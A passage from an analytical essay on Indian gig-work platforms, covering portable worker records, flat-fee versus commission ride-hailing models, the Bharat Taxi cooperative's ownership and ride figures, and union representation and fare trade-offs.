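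$$(90 + 48) \times 1.2 - 6 = ₹159.6$$

which is less than the bottom of the promised range. On a real offer, the worker could dispute the difference.

Self-reporting encourages platforms to adopt only the cheaper part of a remedy. Many already offer bookable slots, but workers complain that high-tier riders take the dinner hours first. A platform could report its slots as a cure for unpredictable work while leaving out the minimum hourly income, which would help riders most. The catalogue should therefore treat a remedy as incomplete unless every part is in place, and a state could make reporting compulsory.

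### Work records that move between apps

Riders who quit a platform leave behind the ratings and trip history they built up there. Kumar and Narayanan also propose a Unified Workers Interface (UWI), which would let workers take these records with them. They model it on UPI, the shared system Indians use to send money between different banks and payment apps.

Each worker would have a single ID that works on every platform. Employers would post jobs in a standard format that states the task, the skills needed and the pay. After each job, the system would add the payment and the customer's feedback to the worker's record, and workers would decide who could see it. A neutral body would run the system and settle disputes.

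The UWI would make it easier for workers to leave a platform, so one that paid badly would risk losing its best-rated riders, though the UWI would not change any platform's objective. The record could also help workers get loans and show the government how much each platform owes towards social security.

A false complaint now hurts a rider on one app. With a portable record under the UWI, it could hurt the rider on all of them. Workers would formally control their data, but they could not realistically refuse to share it if every platform demanded the full record before offering work. Kumar and Narayanan describe the record as permanent, but the system would need a way to correct entries, and old complaints would have to expire.

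The UWI record, like the payment records that Karnataka's Act requires, would leave out waiting time, so it could not show workers' hourly pay without log-in and log-out times.

Kumar and Narayanan suggest that the UWI would make workers' legal status irrelevant in practice, because a verified work history brings benefits that usually come with formal employment. That might be true of loans and insurance, but a record of low pay does not entitle anyone to a minimum wage. Nobody has built the UWI, and unless the law required it, platforms would have little reason to join a system that helps their riders leave.

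### Fees instead of commission

Namma Yatri and Bharat Taxi, two Indian ride-hailing apps, charge drivers a fee and take no commission on ordinary rides. Mathrubhumi reports that Bharat Taxi charges ₹30 a day for cabs and ₹18 for auto-rickshaws. A cab driver who would otherwise pay 20% commission pays less under the fee once the day's fares exceed ₹150.

The flat fee removes a conflict between the platform and the driver. On a commission app, the two divide each fare, and the company can gain by taking a larger share, as Uber did on expensive trips in the UK after it introduced dynamic pricing. With a flat fee, the driver keeps the whole fare, and the platform gains nothing by paying less for a trip.

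But fees create a new conflict over the number of drivers. Suppose passengers in one area pay ₹100,000 in fares a day and the drivers share the rides equally.

| | 50 drivers | 100 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's income from 20% commission | ₹20,000 | ₹20,000 |
| Platform's income from a ₹30 fee | ₹1,500 | ₹3,000 |
| Each driver's income under commission | ₹1,600 | ₹800 |
| Each driver's income under the fee | ₹1,970 | ₹970 |

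Drivers earn more under the fee in both columns. But when the number of drivers doubles, the fee platform's income doubles while each driver's income halves. A commission platform gains from extra drivers only if they bring in more rides, for example by shortening waits. The fee is so low that most drivers would keep paying it even on poor days, so it does little to discourage overcrowding.

The fee also doesn't determine which driver gets the ride. A platform that earns its money from fees has some reason to give every driver enough rides to keep paying, which might spread work more evenly, but at a low level. It still has reason to send the nearest car and, as the Namma Yatri driver's account suggests, to penalise cancellations.

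### A taxi app that drivers partly own

Bharat Taxi goes further by making drivers part-owners. Amit Shah, the minister for cooperation, presented it as an answer to arbitrary deductions, late payments and unfair suspensions on commercial apps (IANS's *Bharat Taxi* (2026)). He argued that laws alone could not solve these problems.

Eight national cooperative bodies, including the dairy cooperative Amul, set up Bharat Taxi in June 2025, and it launched officially in February 2026. According to *Bharat Taxi* (2026), a factsheet from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), a driver can become an owner by buying ₹500 worth of shares, and the board reserves some seats for drivers. PIB does not give the number of seats or say how many drivers have bought shares, so it is unclear whether drivers could outvote the founders on dispatch.

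The cooperative keeps 20% of its earnings as the drivers' capital and distributes 80% according to the kilometres each taxi travels. These payments will be small while fees are its main income, because 80% of a ₹30 daily fee is ₹24, before any running costs. They also go mostly to the drivers who get the most work, so a driver to whom the software assigns fewer trips loses both fares and part of these payments.

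The number of rides is a bigger problem. In August 2026 Shah told parliament that Bharat Taxi had 848,000 registered drivers and averaged 11,106 rides a day, or one for every 76 drivers (Minakshi, 2026, *Bharat Taxi clocks 11,106 daily rides, onboards 8.48 lakh drivers*). Drivers had earned ₹837 million since the service began. That is about ₹990 per registered driver, or roughly ten hours' pay at Zomato's average rate.

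Many of those drivers may never have opened the app after signing up, so the average does not show what a regular driver earns. The ride count is also uncertain. IIM Bangalore, whose researchers developed the platform, puts it at about a million a month, three times Shah's figure. The earnings fit the higher count better. Over the 180 days between the official launch and Shah's cut-off date, they work out to about ₹420 a ride using Shah's daily ride average, which is high for a service that includes bikes and autos, and about ₹140 using IIM Bangalore's. Even at the higher count, there is only one ride a day for every 25 registered drivers.

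PIB's description of the fares is ambiguous because it says the app has no surge pricing but that fares depend on distance, time and "market conditions". Airport booths take a 7% service charge, an exception to the zero-commission rule. PIB does not explain how the software chooses a driver. The app has driver ratings, and the cooperative reviews safety ratings to decide who stays active, so drivers can still lose access. In a February press release, PIB (2026) promises drivers a complaint window but gives no deadline or right of appeal. The government has published no count of complaints.

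Removing commission therefore settles how the fare is divided, but not who gets the ride, who waits or who loses access. A cooperative at least gives drivers a place to decide those questions. For example, members could vote to offer each ride to the lowest-earning driver who is no more than twice as far from the passenger as the nearest driver, and accept that passengers would wait slightly longer. Bharat Taxi would be a good place to test that rule, but there is no public sign that its board has discussed anything like it.

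### Who speaks for the workers, and who pays

Unions' claims to represent workers are hard to check. The Telangana union says more than 390,000 workers joined a one-day strike in July. That would be most of the state's gig workers even if they number nearly 600,000, as Open Magazine reports, and almost all of them if the workforce is much smaller. Platforms could check the figure against their log-in records for that day. Joining a strike is also different from joining a union, and Zomato's average rider worked only 38 days in 2025, which leaves little reason to join one. No Indian platform has met Fairwork's standard of a written commitment to bargain with an independent workers' body. State welfare boards have seats for workers, but governments designed the boards mainly to run benefits.

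An in-app vote would reach more riders than a union meeting. But the platform controls the app, so an outside body should run the vote and keep individual answers secret. It should also publish the results separately for full-time and part-time riders, because a simple majority could let people who ride a few days a month set the rules for those who depend on the work.

Workers can also want opposite things. The Telangana unions asked the state to stop private vehicles, including two-wheelers, from carrying passengers and goods through the apps, or to make their owners register them commercially. That would help licensed auto and cab drivers, but many of the two-wheeler riders are gig workers too, and some could not afford commercial registration. This disagreement is bigger than the one between high and low earners over dispatch, because one group would lose its work entirely.

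Passengers would lose too. According to Kumar and Narayanan, an auto ride of 3 to 3.5 km in Bengaluru costs ₹80 to ₹90, and bike taxis used to charge about half that. Without bike taxis, passengers would pay roughly ₹40 more for the same trip, and some would walk or take the bus instead.

If riders won a rise from ₹28 to ₹32 an order and the platform passed all of it on to customers, someone who orders ten times a month would pay ₹40 more a month. Some customers would order less, but a rider with 90 orders a week would still earn more unless orders fell below 79, a drop of one-eighth. Platforms that have tested different delivery fees know roughly how customers respond, and a union should ask for those results before it decides how much to demand.
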